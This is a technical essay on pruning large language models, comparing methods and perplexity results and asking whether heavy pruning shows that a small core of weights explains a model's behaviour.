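# What heavy pruning of language models shows about redundancy and explanation

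## Pruning and the argument for a small core

Pruning means deleting parameters from a trained neural network. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers in the network's matrices that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. Engineers prune models to make them cheaper to run. A language model goes through its weights again for every piece of text it generates, and *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the time spent moving them through memory usually determines the model's speed. Engineers can delete many of a model's weights with little rise in its average prediction error, and some researchers conclude from this that a small core produces the model's behavior and most of the network is redundant. If they are right, explaining the core would explain the model. Whether the pruning results support this conclusion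 depends on what the deleted weights were doing and what the average error measures.

### How a language model makes a prediction

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, the model predicts the next token over an enormous body of text, and its weights are adjusted slightly after each batch to make the correct tokens more probable. The same training score covers very different kinds of prediction, including arithmetic and literary history. One of Jurafsky and Martin's examples ends with the square root of 4, and another ends with the name of the writer of *A Room of One's Own*.

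Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information between positions in the text. It computes how relevant each earlier position is to the current one, then adds information from those positions, weighted by relevance. An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to get the outputs of its neurons, and multiplies those outputs by a second matrix.

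Every head and every MLP adds its output to a shared running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the total after the last layer $L$ as

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)\Big)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the input token, $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after that layer's heads have added their part. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) A final matrix converts $h_L$ into one score per token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

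Because the network adds together the outputs of its heads and MLPs, deleting a head directly removes only one term from the sum. The network still produces a prediction, often a reasonable one. But the deletion also has an indirect effect. Later heads and MLPs take the running total as their input, so their outputs may change too.

The standard measure of prediction error is the cross-entropy loss. At a single token it equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token: nothing if that probability was 1, about 0.69 if it was one half, about 6.9 if it was one in a thousand. Perplexity, the number that most pruning papers report, is the exponential of the average loss over a text of $N$ tokens:

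$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(\frac{-\ln p_1 - \ln p_2 - \cdots - \ln p_N}{N}\right)$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the model gave to the $k$-th token of the text, given all the tokens before it. Lower is better, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a text has three tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The perplexity is then 4. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual gloss: a model with perplexity $k$ is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among $k$ options. A rise from 5 to 5.5 sounds slight, and on the scale of the loss it is a change of less than 0.1. It means that the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) has fallen from 20% to about 18%.

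### Pruning and ablation

To prune a model, an engineer multiplies its weights $\theta$ entry by entry by a mask $m$, which contains a 0 for each weight to delete and a 1 for each weight to keep. The result is written $m \odot \theta$. Sparsity is the fraction of zeros in the mask. At 90% sparsity, a model with seven billion prunable parameters keeps 700 million. The engineer may delete individual weights anywhere in the matrices or remove whole heads, neurons or layers. Either way, the remaining weights form a subnetwork of the original.

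Ideally, pruning would find the mask and surviving values that give the lowest loss at the chosen sparsity. Randrianantenaina and colleagues point out that nobody can compute this for a large model, because the number of possible masks is astronomical and each choice affects the best values for the surviving weights. Pruning methods therefore rely on shortcuts, such as scoring each weight and deleting the lowest scorers. These methods produce one subnetwork that works, but they don't show that it is the only one.

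Ablation also disables part of a network, usually to find out what that part does. A researcher runs the model on a chosen input, replaces the output of a component $S$, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The replacement may be zero, the component's average output, or its output on some other input. The effect of $S$ is the difference in score between the normal run and the altered one. Ablation affects only the altered run because it leaves the weights unchanged, whereas pruning changes the weights and so affects every input from then on.

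The two operations sometimes have the same effect. Deleting a head, for example, is equivalent to replacing its output with zero on every input. Deleting half the weights across all the matrices leaves every component in place but slightly changes what almost all of them compute. This makes it hard to conclude from a low loss what any particular head does.

The terms "necessary" and "sufficient", from causal reasoning, help describe what a deletion proves. A part is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if it produces the behaviour when everything else is gone. If a tent has two battery lanterns, each bright enough to read by, then each is sufficient for reading and neither is necessary. If the tent has only one lantern, its bulb is necessary but not sufficient, because it gives no light without a battery.

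Barez and colleagues turn both terms into scores. Necessity is the share of the model's performance lost when a researcher ablates $S$, and sufficiency is the share that remains when the researcher ablates everything else. If the tent's performance is 1 when its occupant can read and 0 otherwise, each of the two lanterns scores 0 for necessity and 1 for sufficiency. A high score on one doesn't guarantee a high score on the other, so a researcher who wants to claim both has to run both tests.

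### The small-core argument

The inference from pruning to explanation has four steps.

1. Engineers remove a large fraction of a model's parameters, and its loss barely rises.
2. So the model did not need the removed parameters.
3. So the remaining parameters carry out the model's behaviour.
4. So an explanation of the remaining parameters explains the model.

The parts of this argument come from different literatures. *Junk DNA Hypothesis* (Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2023) describes, and then disputes, a widespread belief among researchers who compress models that the weights they can remove are superfluous. That belief amounts to the first two steps. The later steps come from interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. One of its central methods is to search for circuits, subnetworks proposed as the cause of a particular behaviour. According to *Sparse or Dense?*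 (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026), circuit analysis assumes that a small part of the network accounts for many of the processes under study, and pruning results appear to support this assumption.

An engineer who wants a cheaper model can stop at step 1. If the pruned model performs well on the inputs that customers send, it makes no difference to the engineer what the deleted weights once did. Steps 3 and 4 concern the original model, and for them it makes all the difference. At least six accounts of the deleted weights fit the observation in step 1:

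- The removed weights were unused, in that they contributed nothing on any input; this attacks no step, and it is the account that the argument requires.
- The removed weights duplicated others that stayed behind, which attacks step 3.
- A backup mechanism took over, meaning that a part which did little in the intact model began to do the removed part's work, which also attacks step 3.
- The removed weights matter only on rare inputs, which hardly affect an average, and this attacks step 2.
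- Each removed weight contributed a little to many predictions, and the combined loss was small enough to count as "barely", which again attacks step 2.
- Retraining after the deletion rebuilt in the surviving weights what pruning had destroyed, which attacks step 2 and, because the survivors have changed, step 3.

Duplication and backup undermine the argument because "the model does not need this part" can mean two things. It can mean that the behaviour survives the part's removal, which step 1 supports, at least for the behaviour that the loss measures. It can also mean that the part was doing nothing, and step 3 relies on this stronger claim. In the lantern example, suppose both lanterns were lit when someone carried one away. The reader can still read, but the removed lantern was supplying half the light. Or suppose the second lantern was off, with a sensor that switches it on in the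 dark. The removed lantern was then supplying all the light, and a careful study of the remaining one would describe a lamp that had never been on before. In both cases the remaining lantern gives enough light to read by, but it was not lighting the tent on its own before the other was removed.

Rare inputs and small contributions raise a problem earlier in the argument, with the phrase "barely rises". The same small rise in loss, averaged over ordinary text, can come from a serious failure on a few tokens or a slight one on nearly all of them. Yin and colleagues argue for an account similar to the rare-input one, in which small weights hold knowledge that difficult tasks require and easy ones do not. They call it the junk DNA hypothesis. Only about 2% of the human genome codes for proteins, and biologists once dismissed the rest as junk, but some of it later proved to regulate genes. The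 analogy proves nothing about language models, but it illustrates the mistake at issue in step 2, which is to conclude that a part is idle after checking only one kind of work.

Retraining raises a different problem because it changes the network under study. Many pruning methods continue training during or after the deletions, and the surviving weights adjust to compensate. The method of Randrianantenaina and colleagues adds a trainable correction $\delta$ to some of the surviving weights, so that the final weights are $m \odot (\theta + \delta)$ instead of $m \odot \theta$. This is sensible engineering, but the network that achieves the low loss did not exist inside the original. The result shows that a network of that size can learn the task from a good starting point, not that the original model was performing the task with those weights alone.

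These accounts can all be true of one model, each for a different share of its weights, but they imply different results, so experiments can separate them. If the deleted weights were unused, deleting them should not change the output for any input. Kervadec and colleagues mention the clearest candidates, "dead" neurons that never activate. If the weights were duplicated, the other copy could have been deleted instead, but deleting both would break the behaviour. If a backup took over, the outputs of the surviving parts should change on the inputs where the deleted part used to act. If the deleted weights served rare inputs, the damage should be large and confined to those inputs. If they made many small contributions, the damage should be slight and spread over most of the text. To test whether retraining made up for the deletion, one can apply the same mask to the original weights and measure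 the loss without further training.

### Why a small core would matter

Interpretability researchers have a practical reason to hope that the argument holds, because a small core would take less work to explain. Barez and colleagues list poor scaling among the main limits of their field, because the computation behind a complex behaviour may involve many components, and tracing it takes computing power and, above all, researchers' time. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses parameter decomposition, a method that writes a network's weights as a sum of simple pieces, only some of which matter on any one input. Most prompts, including simple ones, still activate hundreds of pieces, too many to analyse at once. Researchers have to prune these further, for one prediction in one sentence, before they can study the result.

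If a language model had a core of a few percent of its weights, researchers could avoid much of this labour by mapping the core once and ignoring the rest. They could also check the core for dangerous behaviour, with some confidence that nothing important lay outside it. An error in step 2 or step 3 would hurt this safety check most, because pruning can easily remove behaviour that appears only on rare inputs, which is the kind of behaviour safety checks are meant to find.

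One way around the problem is to make the network sparse from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train models in which most weights are zero throughout, so that each neuron has only a few connections for a researcher to follow. The sparse network is the full model, so there are no deleted weights to account for until the researchers prune it to isolate the part responsible for a single task.

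Pruning an ordinary model offers no such guarantee, and a smaller network isn't necessarily simpler. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), on transformers that process images, disputes the common expectation that sparse networks are easier to interpret when the sparsity comes from pruning. The seven-billion-parameter model at 90% sparsity still has 700 million weights to explain, and the pruning method chose them to keep the loss low, not to make their computations understandable to a person.

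## How weights are chosen for removal and how many can go

Magnitude pruning, the simplest method, removes the smallest weights. It scores the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ of a matrix by its absolute value, $|W_{ij}|$, and sets the lowest scorers to zero. It needs no sample text and almost no computing power. It worked well on smaller networks, but in large language models it can remove only a small share of the weights before accuracy drops. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) tested it on OPT-175B, Meta's 175-billion-parameter model from 2022. Accuracy held only up to 10% of weights removed and collapsed beyond 30%.

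A weight's effect depends on the number it multiplies as well as on its own size. In language models above roughly six billion parameters, a few entries of the vectors that pass between layers are about 100 times larger than the rest. A small weight on one of these entries can matter more than a large weight elsewhere, as Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, point out. Their method, Wanda, multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its input:

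$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

Here $X_j$ lists the values that input $j$ takes over some calibration text (128 passages from the web), and $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Each row of the matrix holds the weights for one output. Wanda deletes the same fraction of weights from every row, lowest scores first, and leaves the rest unchanged.

Suppose a neuron computes $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 2$, and an engineer wants to delete one weight. The calibration text has two tokens. The inputs are $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 1$ on token A, and $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 0$ on token B. Magnitude pruning deletes $w_1$ because it is the smaller weight. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the norm of its input across both tokens. The norms are $\sqrt{16+9} = 5$ for $x_1$ and $\sqrt{1+0} = 1$ for $x_2$, so $w_1$ scores $1 \times 5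 = 5$ and $w_2$ scores $2 \times 1 = 2$. Wanda deletes $w_2$ because its score is lower.

| Change to the neuron | Output on A | Output on B | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Delete $w_1$ (magnitude pruning) | 2 | 0 | 25 |
| Delete $w_2$ (Wanda) | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Delete $w_2$ and raise $w_1$ to 1.32 (SparseGPT) | 5.28 | 3.96 | 1.44 |

Pruning with Wanda gives the smaller error here, 4 rather than 25. These errors are the squares of the two Wanda scores, because a weight's squared score equals the error from deleting that weight and changing nothing else.

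### Repairing the layer after a deletion

The last row of the table shows what SparseGPT, Frantar and Alistarh's method, adds. It deletes a weight and then adjusts others to cancel as much of the error as possible. For each matrix $W$ with calibration inputs $X$, it looks for a mask $M$ and new weights $\widehat{W}$ that minimise

$$\lVert WX - (M \odot \widehat{W})X \rVert_2^2$$

so that the layer's outputs on the calibration text stay close to what they were. An exact search is again out of reach, so SparseGPT relies on a rule from the early 1990s, Optimal Brain Surgeon, which handles one deletion at a time:

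1. Compute $H = XX^\top$. Its entry for inputs $j$ and $k$ is the sum of their products over the calibration tokens.
2. For each weight $w_m$ in a row, compute the error that would remain if the method deleted $w_m$ and adjusted the others in the best way: $\varepsilon_m = w_m^2 / [H^{-1}]_{mm}$.
3. Delete a weight with a low $\varepsilon_m$, and add to the row the correction $\delta = -\dfrac{w_m}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}} H^{-1}_{:,m}$, where $H^{-1}_{:,m}$ is column $m$ of the inverse.

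In the example, $H$ has 25 and 1 on its diagonal and 4 off it. After correction, deleting $w_1$ leaves an error of 9 and deleting $w_2$ leaves 1.44, so $w_2$ is the weight to remove. The correction is $(0.32, -2)$, which sets $w_2$ to zero and raises $w_1$ from 1 to 1.32. This helps because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both larger on token A, so a larger $w_1$ can compensate for the missing $w_2$. The correction reduces the total error from 4 to 1.44, but it also makes the output wrong on token B, where deleting $w_2$ alone had caused no error.

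If the inputs did not overlap, the off-diagonal entries of $H$ would be zero and no repair would be possible. The formula for $\varepsilon_m$ would then reduce to the square of Wanda's score. Sun and colleagues present Wanda as this simplification of SparseGPT and report that it computes scores up to 300 times faster.

An exact repair would require a separate matrix inversion for every row. SparseGPT avoids this by working through the columns from left to right and adjusting only weights it has not yet reached, which lets all rows share one series of inverses. The new value of a surviving weight therefore depends partly on the order of the columns, and Frantar and Alistarh keep the order in which the model stores them. SparseGPT can prune OPT-175B in under 4.5 hours.

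Which weights are best to remove depends partly on whether the remaining weights will be adjusted afterward. In *Fast and Effective Weight Update for Pruned Large Language Models* (2024), Vladimír Boža selects weights by Wanda's rule and then adjusts the rest to compensate for the removal. Sun and colleagues had found that removing the same share of weights from every row was consistently better than ranking weights across the whole layer. Boža found this restriction slightly harmful when the remaining weights were adjusted, so he ranked weights across the whole layer instead.

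### Pruning against the model's overall loss

Wanda and SparseGPT choose which weights to remove one layer at a time, and small errors accumulate from one layer to the next. Several methods from 2026 instead use the loss at the model's final output and train the model while pruning it. ELSA, by Lee and colleagues, keeps a second copy of the weights, which must be sparse, and alternates between training the first copy and pulling the two together. The method takes a lot of memory.

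ETAPS, the method that Randrianantenaina and colleagues introduced in 2026, was designed to reduce that cost. It scores a weight by its size multiplied by the average size of its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. It then removes weights in up to 32 stages, with training in between. If the target sparsity is $S_{\max}$ and there are $P$ stages, the sparsity after stage $i$ is

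$$S_i = S_{\max}\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{i}{P}\right)^3\right]$$

so that seven eighths of the deletions come in the first half of the stages and later cuts are smaller. On LLaMA-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, this gradual route to 90% sparsity ended at a perplexity of 20.98, against 34.17 when ETAPS made the whole cut at once. At 50% sparsity the single cut did slightly better.

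Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, follow a similar schedule but train every surviving weight. Their method, BEST, estimates how much the loss would rise if a weight $w_i$ were set to zero. Near the end of training the gradient is close to zero, so the main term is $\tfrac{1}{2}H_{ii}w_i^2$, where $H_{ii}$ now stands for the curvature of the loss along that weight. BEST approximates the curvature with a running average of squared gradients, which the training software already keeps.

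### Removing heads and layers

Engineers can also remove whole layers, and the idea that some layers are redundant attracted much attention in 2024. In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) scored each layer by how much it changed the residual stream. The score, Block Influence, is one minus the average cosine similarity between the vectors entering a layer and those leaving it. They deleted the lowest-scoring layers without changing the remaining weights. Removing 10 of LLaMA-2-13B's 40 layers lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 55.0 to 52.2. Their main results table gives 54.69 for about the same cut.

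Other measurements from the same work give weaker support for redundancy. When Men and colleagues removed 5 of 32 layers from a lower-precision version of LLaMA-2-7B, its MMLU score stayed at 43.17, but its perplexity rose from 8.03 to 11.42. The deleted layers had been improving the model's predictions in ways that did not affect its MMLU score.

Gromov and colleagues also proposed, in 2024, removing layers from the deeper part of the network, where neighbouring layers tend to be most alike. *Prune, Update and Trim* (Coello de Portugal Mecke, Hanika and Schmidt-Thieme, 2026) later tested both approaches on newer models at higher sparsity. At 50% sparsity, perplexity on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 6.4 to about 14,000 with ShortGPT and about 53,000 with the deeper-layer method. The paper's own method, which removes attention heads and MLP neurons and recalculates the remaining MLP weights by least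 squares, much as SparseGPT does, reached 39.25, about six times the original perplexity. The early results therefore support removing perhaps a quarter of the layers, with some loss, but not reducing a model to a small core of layers.

### How many weights can go

The table below gives perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard test text from Wikipedia. The figures for OPT-1.3B come from Randrianantenaina and colleagues, and those for LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-3-8B (a 2025 model from Alibaba) come from Jang and colleagues.

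| Model and method | Surviving weights | 50% | 70% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OPT-1.3B (unpruned: 14.61)** | | | | | | |
| Magnitude | unchanged | 1818 | 9592 | 27,000 | – | – |
| Wanda | unchanged | 18.39 | 101.0 | 13,000 | – | – |
| SparseGPT | adjusted by layer | 17.43 | 49.91 | 6416 | – | – |
| ELSA | retrained | 19.55 | 25.32 | 60.96 | – | – |
| ETAPS | partly retrained | 14.84 | 20.26 | 54.64 | – | – |
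| **LLaMA-2-7B (unpruned: 5.47)** | | | | | | |
| Wanda | unchanged | – | 69.91 | 9313 | 14,000 | 640,000 |
| SparseGPT | adjusted by layer | – | 26.02 | 1514 | 5619 | no valid output |
| SparseGPT, then training | retrained | – | 7.74 | 13.41 | 18.75 | 35.53 |
| BEST | retrained | – | 7.52 | 11.60 | 13.48 | 19.67 |
| **Qwen-3-8B (unpruned: 6.93)** | | | | | | |
| Wanda | unchanged | – | 50.17 | 28,000 | 110,000 | 320,000 |
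| SparseGPT | adjusted by layer | – | 20.43 | 369.1 | 1857 | 38,000 |
| SparseGPT, then training | retrained | – | 9.27 | 16.14 | 23.83 | 38.03 |
| BEST | retrained | – | 9.00 | 13.49 | 16.08 | 23.39 |

At 50% sparsity, ETAPS gives the best result. It raises the perplexity of OPT-1.3B only slightly, from 14.61 to 14.84, which adds less than 0.02 to the loss. Wanda and SparseGPT do noticeably worse but still leave a working model.

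With 70% of the weights removed, only the retrained models remain close to the originals. The best result for LLaMA-2-7B is a rise in perplexity from 5.47 to 7.52, a 0.32 increase in loss. That is almost three times the 0.11 gap between the unpruned 7B model and the unpruned 13B model, which has a perplexity of 4.88. The ability to work through arithmetic problems declines far more than the average.

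With 90% of the weights removed, the loss rises by 0.75, more than the gap of 0.50 between LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-70B. At 99%, the typical probability of the correct token falls from 18% to 5%. That is remarkably good for a network with one weight in a hundred, but it is still a large decline. Without retraining, the network can no longer predict text at 99%. A model that guessed evenly among LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 32,000, and Wanda's is twenty times that.

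A pruned model can also be compared with an unpruned model of similar size. Jang and colleagues pruned OPT-1.3B to 90.5% sparsity, which left it with about as many weights as OPT-125M, the smallest model in the same family. The pruned model had a perplexity of 25.23, compared with 27.60 for OPT-125M. Pruning the larger model therefore produced a slightly better small model, but most of the larger model's advantage was lost.

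*Effective Model Pruning* (Wang, Guralnik and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores themselves to set how many components to keep. It divides each score by the total to get shares $\omega_i$, then keeps the top $1/\sum_i \omega_i^2$ components, rounded down. This rule keeps everything if all scores are equal, and only the top few components if their scores dominate. In the paper's tests on several kinds of network, performance began to suffer soon after pruning went past this point. The formula is a useful rule of thumb for engineers, but it depends only on the spread of the scores, so it doesn't count the weights that a network uses. For example, if weights follow a normal distribution and are scored by size, it keeps about 64% of them, whether or not the network has learned anything.

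### Model size and further training

Moderate pruning harms larger models less. When Sun and colleagues used Wanda to remove half the weights of LLaMA-7B, its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 59.99% to 54.21%. The 65-billion-parameter version fell only from 66.97% to 66.67%. Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues found the same tendency when removing attention heads and neurons from the Qwen-3 family. At 50% sparsity, their method multiplied perplexity by about five in the smallest, 0.6-billion-parameter model and by two in the largest, 32-billion-parameter one.

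When 90% of the weights are removed, larger models hold up only slightly better than smaller ones. With ETAPS, perplexity rose from 5.47 to 20.98 on the 7B version of LLaMA-2, from 4.88 to 17.50 on the 13B version and from 3.32 to 11.69 on the 70B version. These are increases in loss of 1.34, 1.28 and 1.26. The comparison is not perfectly even, because ETAPS could adjust a smaller fraction of the weights in the larger models. Each figure also comes from a single run. Still, the results give little reason to expect that very large models need only a tiny fraction of their weights, and a model that can lose half its weights may need most of the rest.

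The amount of training during or after pruning also changes the result. ETAPS and ELSA use about 67 million tokens of text, while BEST's main results use 524 million, so the figures for the different methods are not directly comparable. Jang and colleagues ran BEST on LLaMA-2-7B with only as much text as ELSA uses. Perplexity at 90% sparsity was 18.84, compared with 11.60 with the full amount, and at 99% it was 41.05, compared with 19.67. The longer runs also used a different, cleaner collection of text, which may explain part of the improvement. The sparsity a model can tolerate therefore rises with the amount of training and is not a fixed property of the original model.

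### What the surviving weights show about the original

Sun and colleagues note that Wanda's success suggests large models contain effective sparse subnetworks that are "exact", with weights unchanged from the original model, whereas SparseGPT finds subnetworks whose weights are only close to the originals. This difference matters for the third step of the small-core argument, which is about what the surviving weights did in the original model.

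The best evidence that a subset of a model's weights is sufficient comes from pruning without updating the weights that remain. Half of LLaMA-65B's weights, at their original values, score within half a point of the full model, so they are sufficient for the tasks tested. The evidence is weaker for smaller subsets. Randrianantenaina and colleagues ran ETAPS on LLaMA-2-7B without its training step, using gradients to choose which weights to keep but not to update them. Perplexity rose from 8.31 at 50% sparsity to 22.52 at 70% and 463 at 90%. None of these methods has so far found a tenth of this model that works well without updates, though a better mask might exist, since no one can search them all.

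Local repair supports a weaker conclusion. SparseGPT keeps each layer's outputs close to the original outputs, at least on text like the calibration text. An explanation of what a layer outputs may therefore carry over to the original model, but an explanation of how it computes those outputs may not. In the example above, the repaired neuron's output $y$ depends on $x_1$ alone, with a weight of 1.32. In the original neuron, that weight was 1, and $x_2$ supplied a third of the output on token A.

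Retraining weakens the inference further. Jang and colleagues pruned LLaMA-2-7B to 70% sparsity in three ways, then trained the remaining weights on the same amount of text without changing the masks. Perplexity fell from 26.02 to 7.74 after SparseGPT pruning and from 69.91 to 8.06 after Wanda. Magnitude pruning left a perplexity of 44,000, worse than guessing, but training brought it down to 7.72, the lowest of the three. A low loss after retraining therefore can't show that the remaining weights could do the original network's work on their own, since those left by magnitude pruning plainly couldn't before they were retrained.

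There is still good evidence that pruned models keep something useful from the original. Meta trained LLaMA-2 on more than two trillion tokens, and the retraining used less than 0.03% of that, so the remaining weights must have kept much of what the original had learned. The choice of weights also matters more as fewer remain. At 99% sparsity, the retrained networks finished at 50.40 for magnitude pruning and 35.53 for SparseGPT. But a network can keep useful weights and still combine them differently, and tests with retrained random subnetworks show more directly how much the choice of weights matters.

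Training can matter a lot to a pruned network even if most of the surviving weights keep their exact values. In the 90%-sparse LLaMA-2-7B that ETAPS produces, training can alter only about 72 million of the 648 million surviving weights, or one in nine. The perplexity is 20.98 with training and 463 without it. Training also affects the scores used to choose which weights to keep, so the two runs kept different weights, and the altered values may not account for the whole gap. At 99% sparsity, training can alter about seven in ten surviving weights. A researcher who explained either network would partly be explaining a solution that training found after the deletions began.

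## What an average score leaves out

Perplexity averages a model's loss over every token of a test text, and researchers often use it to judge how much pruning has changed the model. *POP*, for example, a 2026 paper on pruning a model while it runs, measures perplexity on Wikipedia text and takes a low score to mean that the pruned model's probabilities stay close to the original's. Step 2 of the small-core argument depends on a similar reading, because it moves from a small rise in average loss to the claim that the model did not need the deleted weights.

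### A rare failure in the average

Suppose that a certain behaviour, such as refusing a dangerous request, determines 1 token in 10,000. Before pruning, the loss on those tokens is 0.1, so the model gives the correct token a probability of about 90%. Pruning raises the loss to 8, a probability of about 1 in 3,000. The behaviour has gone. If nothing else changes, the average loss rises by

$$\frac{8 - 0.1}{10{,}000} = 0.00079$$

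and a perplexity of 10 becomes $10 \times e^{0.00079}$, or about 10.008. More common behaviours leave a larger trace:

| Share of tokens that fail | Rise in average loss | Perplexity (10 before pruning) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00079 | 10.008 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0079 | 10.08 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.079 | 10.82 |

Actual pruning results are consistent with many such failures. When ETAPS removed half the weights of OPT-1.3B, the loss rose by about 0.016. The complete failure of 20 behaviours that each determine 1 token in 10,000 would account for that increase. At 70% sparsity, BEST raised the loss of LLaMA-2-7B by 0.32. This could come from the correct token losing about a quarter of its probability everywhere, or from 4% of tokens failing as badly as in the example while the rest stayed the same, and perplexity would be the same in both cases.

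The average does limit how much common behaviours can worsen. If a behaviour determines a fraction $f$ of the tokens, and no other token improves, its loss can rise by at most the average rise divided by $f$. For the pruned OPT-1.3B, the loss on a behaviour that determines one token in ten can rise by at most 0.16. For a behaviour that determines one token in 10,000, the limit is about 160, which is too high to rule anything out. These limits fail if other tokens improve, as they may when engineers retrain the pruned model. An improvement of 0.0008 on each of the other tokens would completely hide the rare failure. A test text made of encyclopedia articles may also contain no dangerous requests.

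Perplexity can rank two pruned models wrongly for a specific task. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) pruned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and tested it on unfinished sentences that name two people. In one, Mary and John visit a shop and John hands someone a drink, so the next word should be "Mary". The original model preferred the right name in 94.8% of cases. After they deleted the 30% of MLP neurons that scored lowest by magnitude, it did so in only 17.7%, far worse than guessing between the two names. Yet its perplexity was 74.6, better than the 140.1 of a model that had lost 30% of its attention heads at random and still chose correctly in 36.4% of cases. Both models were badly damaged, since the original perplexity was 11.5, so the experiment doesn't show that a tiny rise in perplexity can hide a failure.

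A researcher who knows which behaviour to check can measure the loss at the tokens where it appears. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) similarly compares pairs of nearly identical prompts and calculates how much of the difference in perplexity comes from the few words that matter. These methods work only for behaviours that someone has thought to test.

### Measuring distance from the original model

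Loss compares a model's prediction with the correct token. To find out how much pruning changed the model, researchers can instead compare its predictions with the original's. Two common measures are Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and total variation distance. If the original gives token $v$ a probability $p_v$ and the pruned model gives it $q_v$, then

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_v p_v \ln\frac{p_v}{q_v}, \qquad \mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v |p_v - q_v|$$

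Both are zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. As Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, total variation is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one prediction into the other. A value of 0.25 means that a quarter of the probability would have to move.

The table compares two predictions, each with three possible tokens.

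| Original | Pruned | TV | KL | Most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.022 | changes |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.116 | stays the same |

In the top row, a different token is now the most likely. If the correct token is the one with probability 0.10, the loss does not change. In the bottom row, twice as much probability has moved, but the most likely token is the same.

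At each position, the rise in loss is $\ln(p/q)$ for the correct token, where $p$ is the original model's probability and $q$ is the pruned model's. KL averages $\ln(p_v/q_v)$ over all tokens $v$, weighted by $p_v$. If the original's probabilities were exactly right for the text, the expected rise in loss would equal the average KL. *POP*'s reading of perplexity is therefore reasonable as a rough guide on text that the original predicts well. Where the original was wrong, a pruned model can improve by moving away from it, so loss can fall while KL rises.

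Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, make a stronger case against perplexity, but part of it is overstated. They added random noise to the log-probabilities of a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model. Perplexity stayed at 5.70 while the share of tokens the model predicted correctly fell from 61.3% to 21.5%. This can happen only if the noisy probabilities no longer add up to one. Rescaling them, as a real model's softmax does, would raise the average loss by roughly the KL divergence. Even the mildest noise, with a KL of 0.20, would then push perplexity to about 7, so perplexity does reflect random damage spread over a whole text.

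KL and total variation are never negative at any position, so improvements on some tokens can't cancel damage on others. But researchers usually average these measures over a text too, so damage to a rare behaviour still barely changes the score. The failure on 1 token in 10,000 would add about 0.0007 to the average KL and 0.00009 to the average total variation.

### Answers that change while accuracy holds

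Accuracy can also hide changes caused by compression, because answers that go from wrong to right offset answers that go from right to wrong. Dutta and colleagues count both kinds of change as "flips" and add them together, so they don't cancel out.

Most of the results come from quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits instead of deleting it. One test compressed a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model from 16 bits per weight to 4 and ran it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The original model answered about 632 of every 1,000 questions correctly. After compression, 32 of those answers became wrong, and 49 of the 368 wrong answers changed, about half of them to the right answer. Accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points, but 5.65% of the answers switched between right and wrong.

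Gains nearly match losses because the model is less confident in its wrong answers. The gap in probability between its top two options averaged 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A small disturbance therefore changes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, and some of those changes produce the right answer by chance.

Across the quantized models, accuracy on most tests stayed within about two points of the original, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. Dutta and colleagues also tested pruning, on fewer models and tasks. When they pruned LLaMA-2-13B with Wanda or removed its last layers, flips appeared early, when accuracy was unchanged, and increased steadily as they removed more. So an unchanged exam score, like the one Men and colleagues found after removing 5 of LLaMA-2-7B's 32 layers, doesn't show that the model still gives the same answers.

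### How divergence becomes changed decisions

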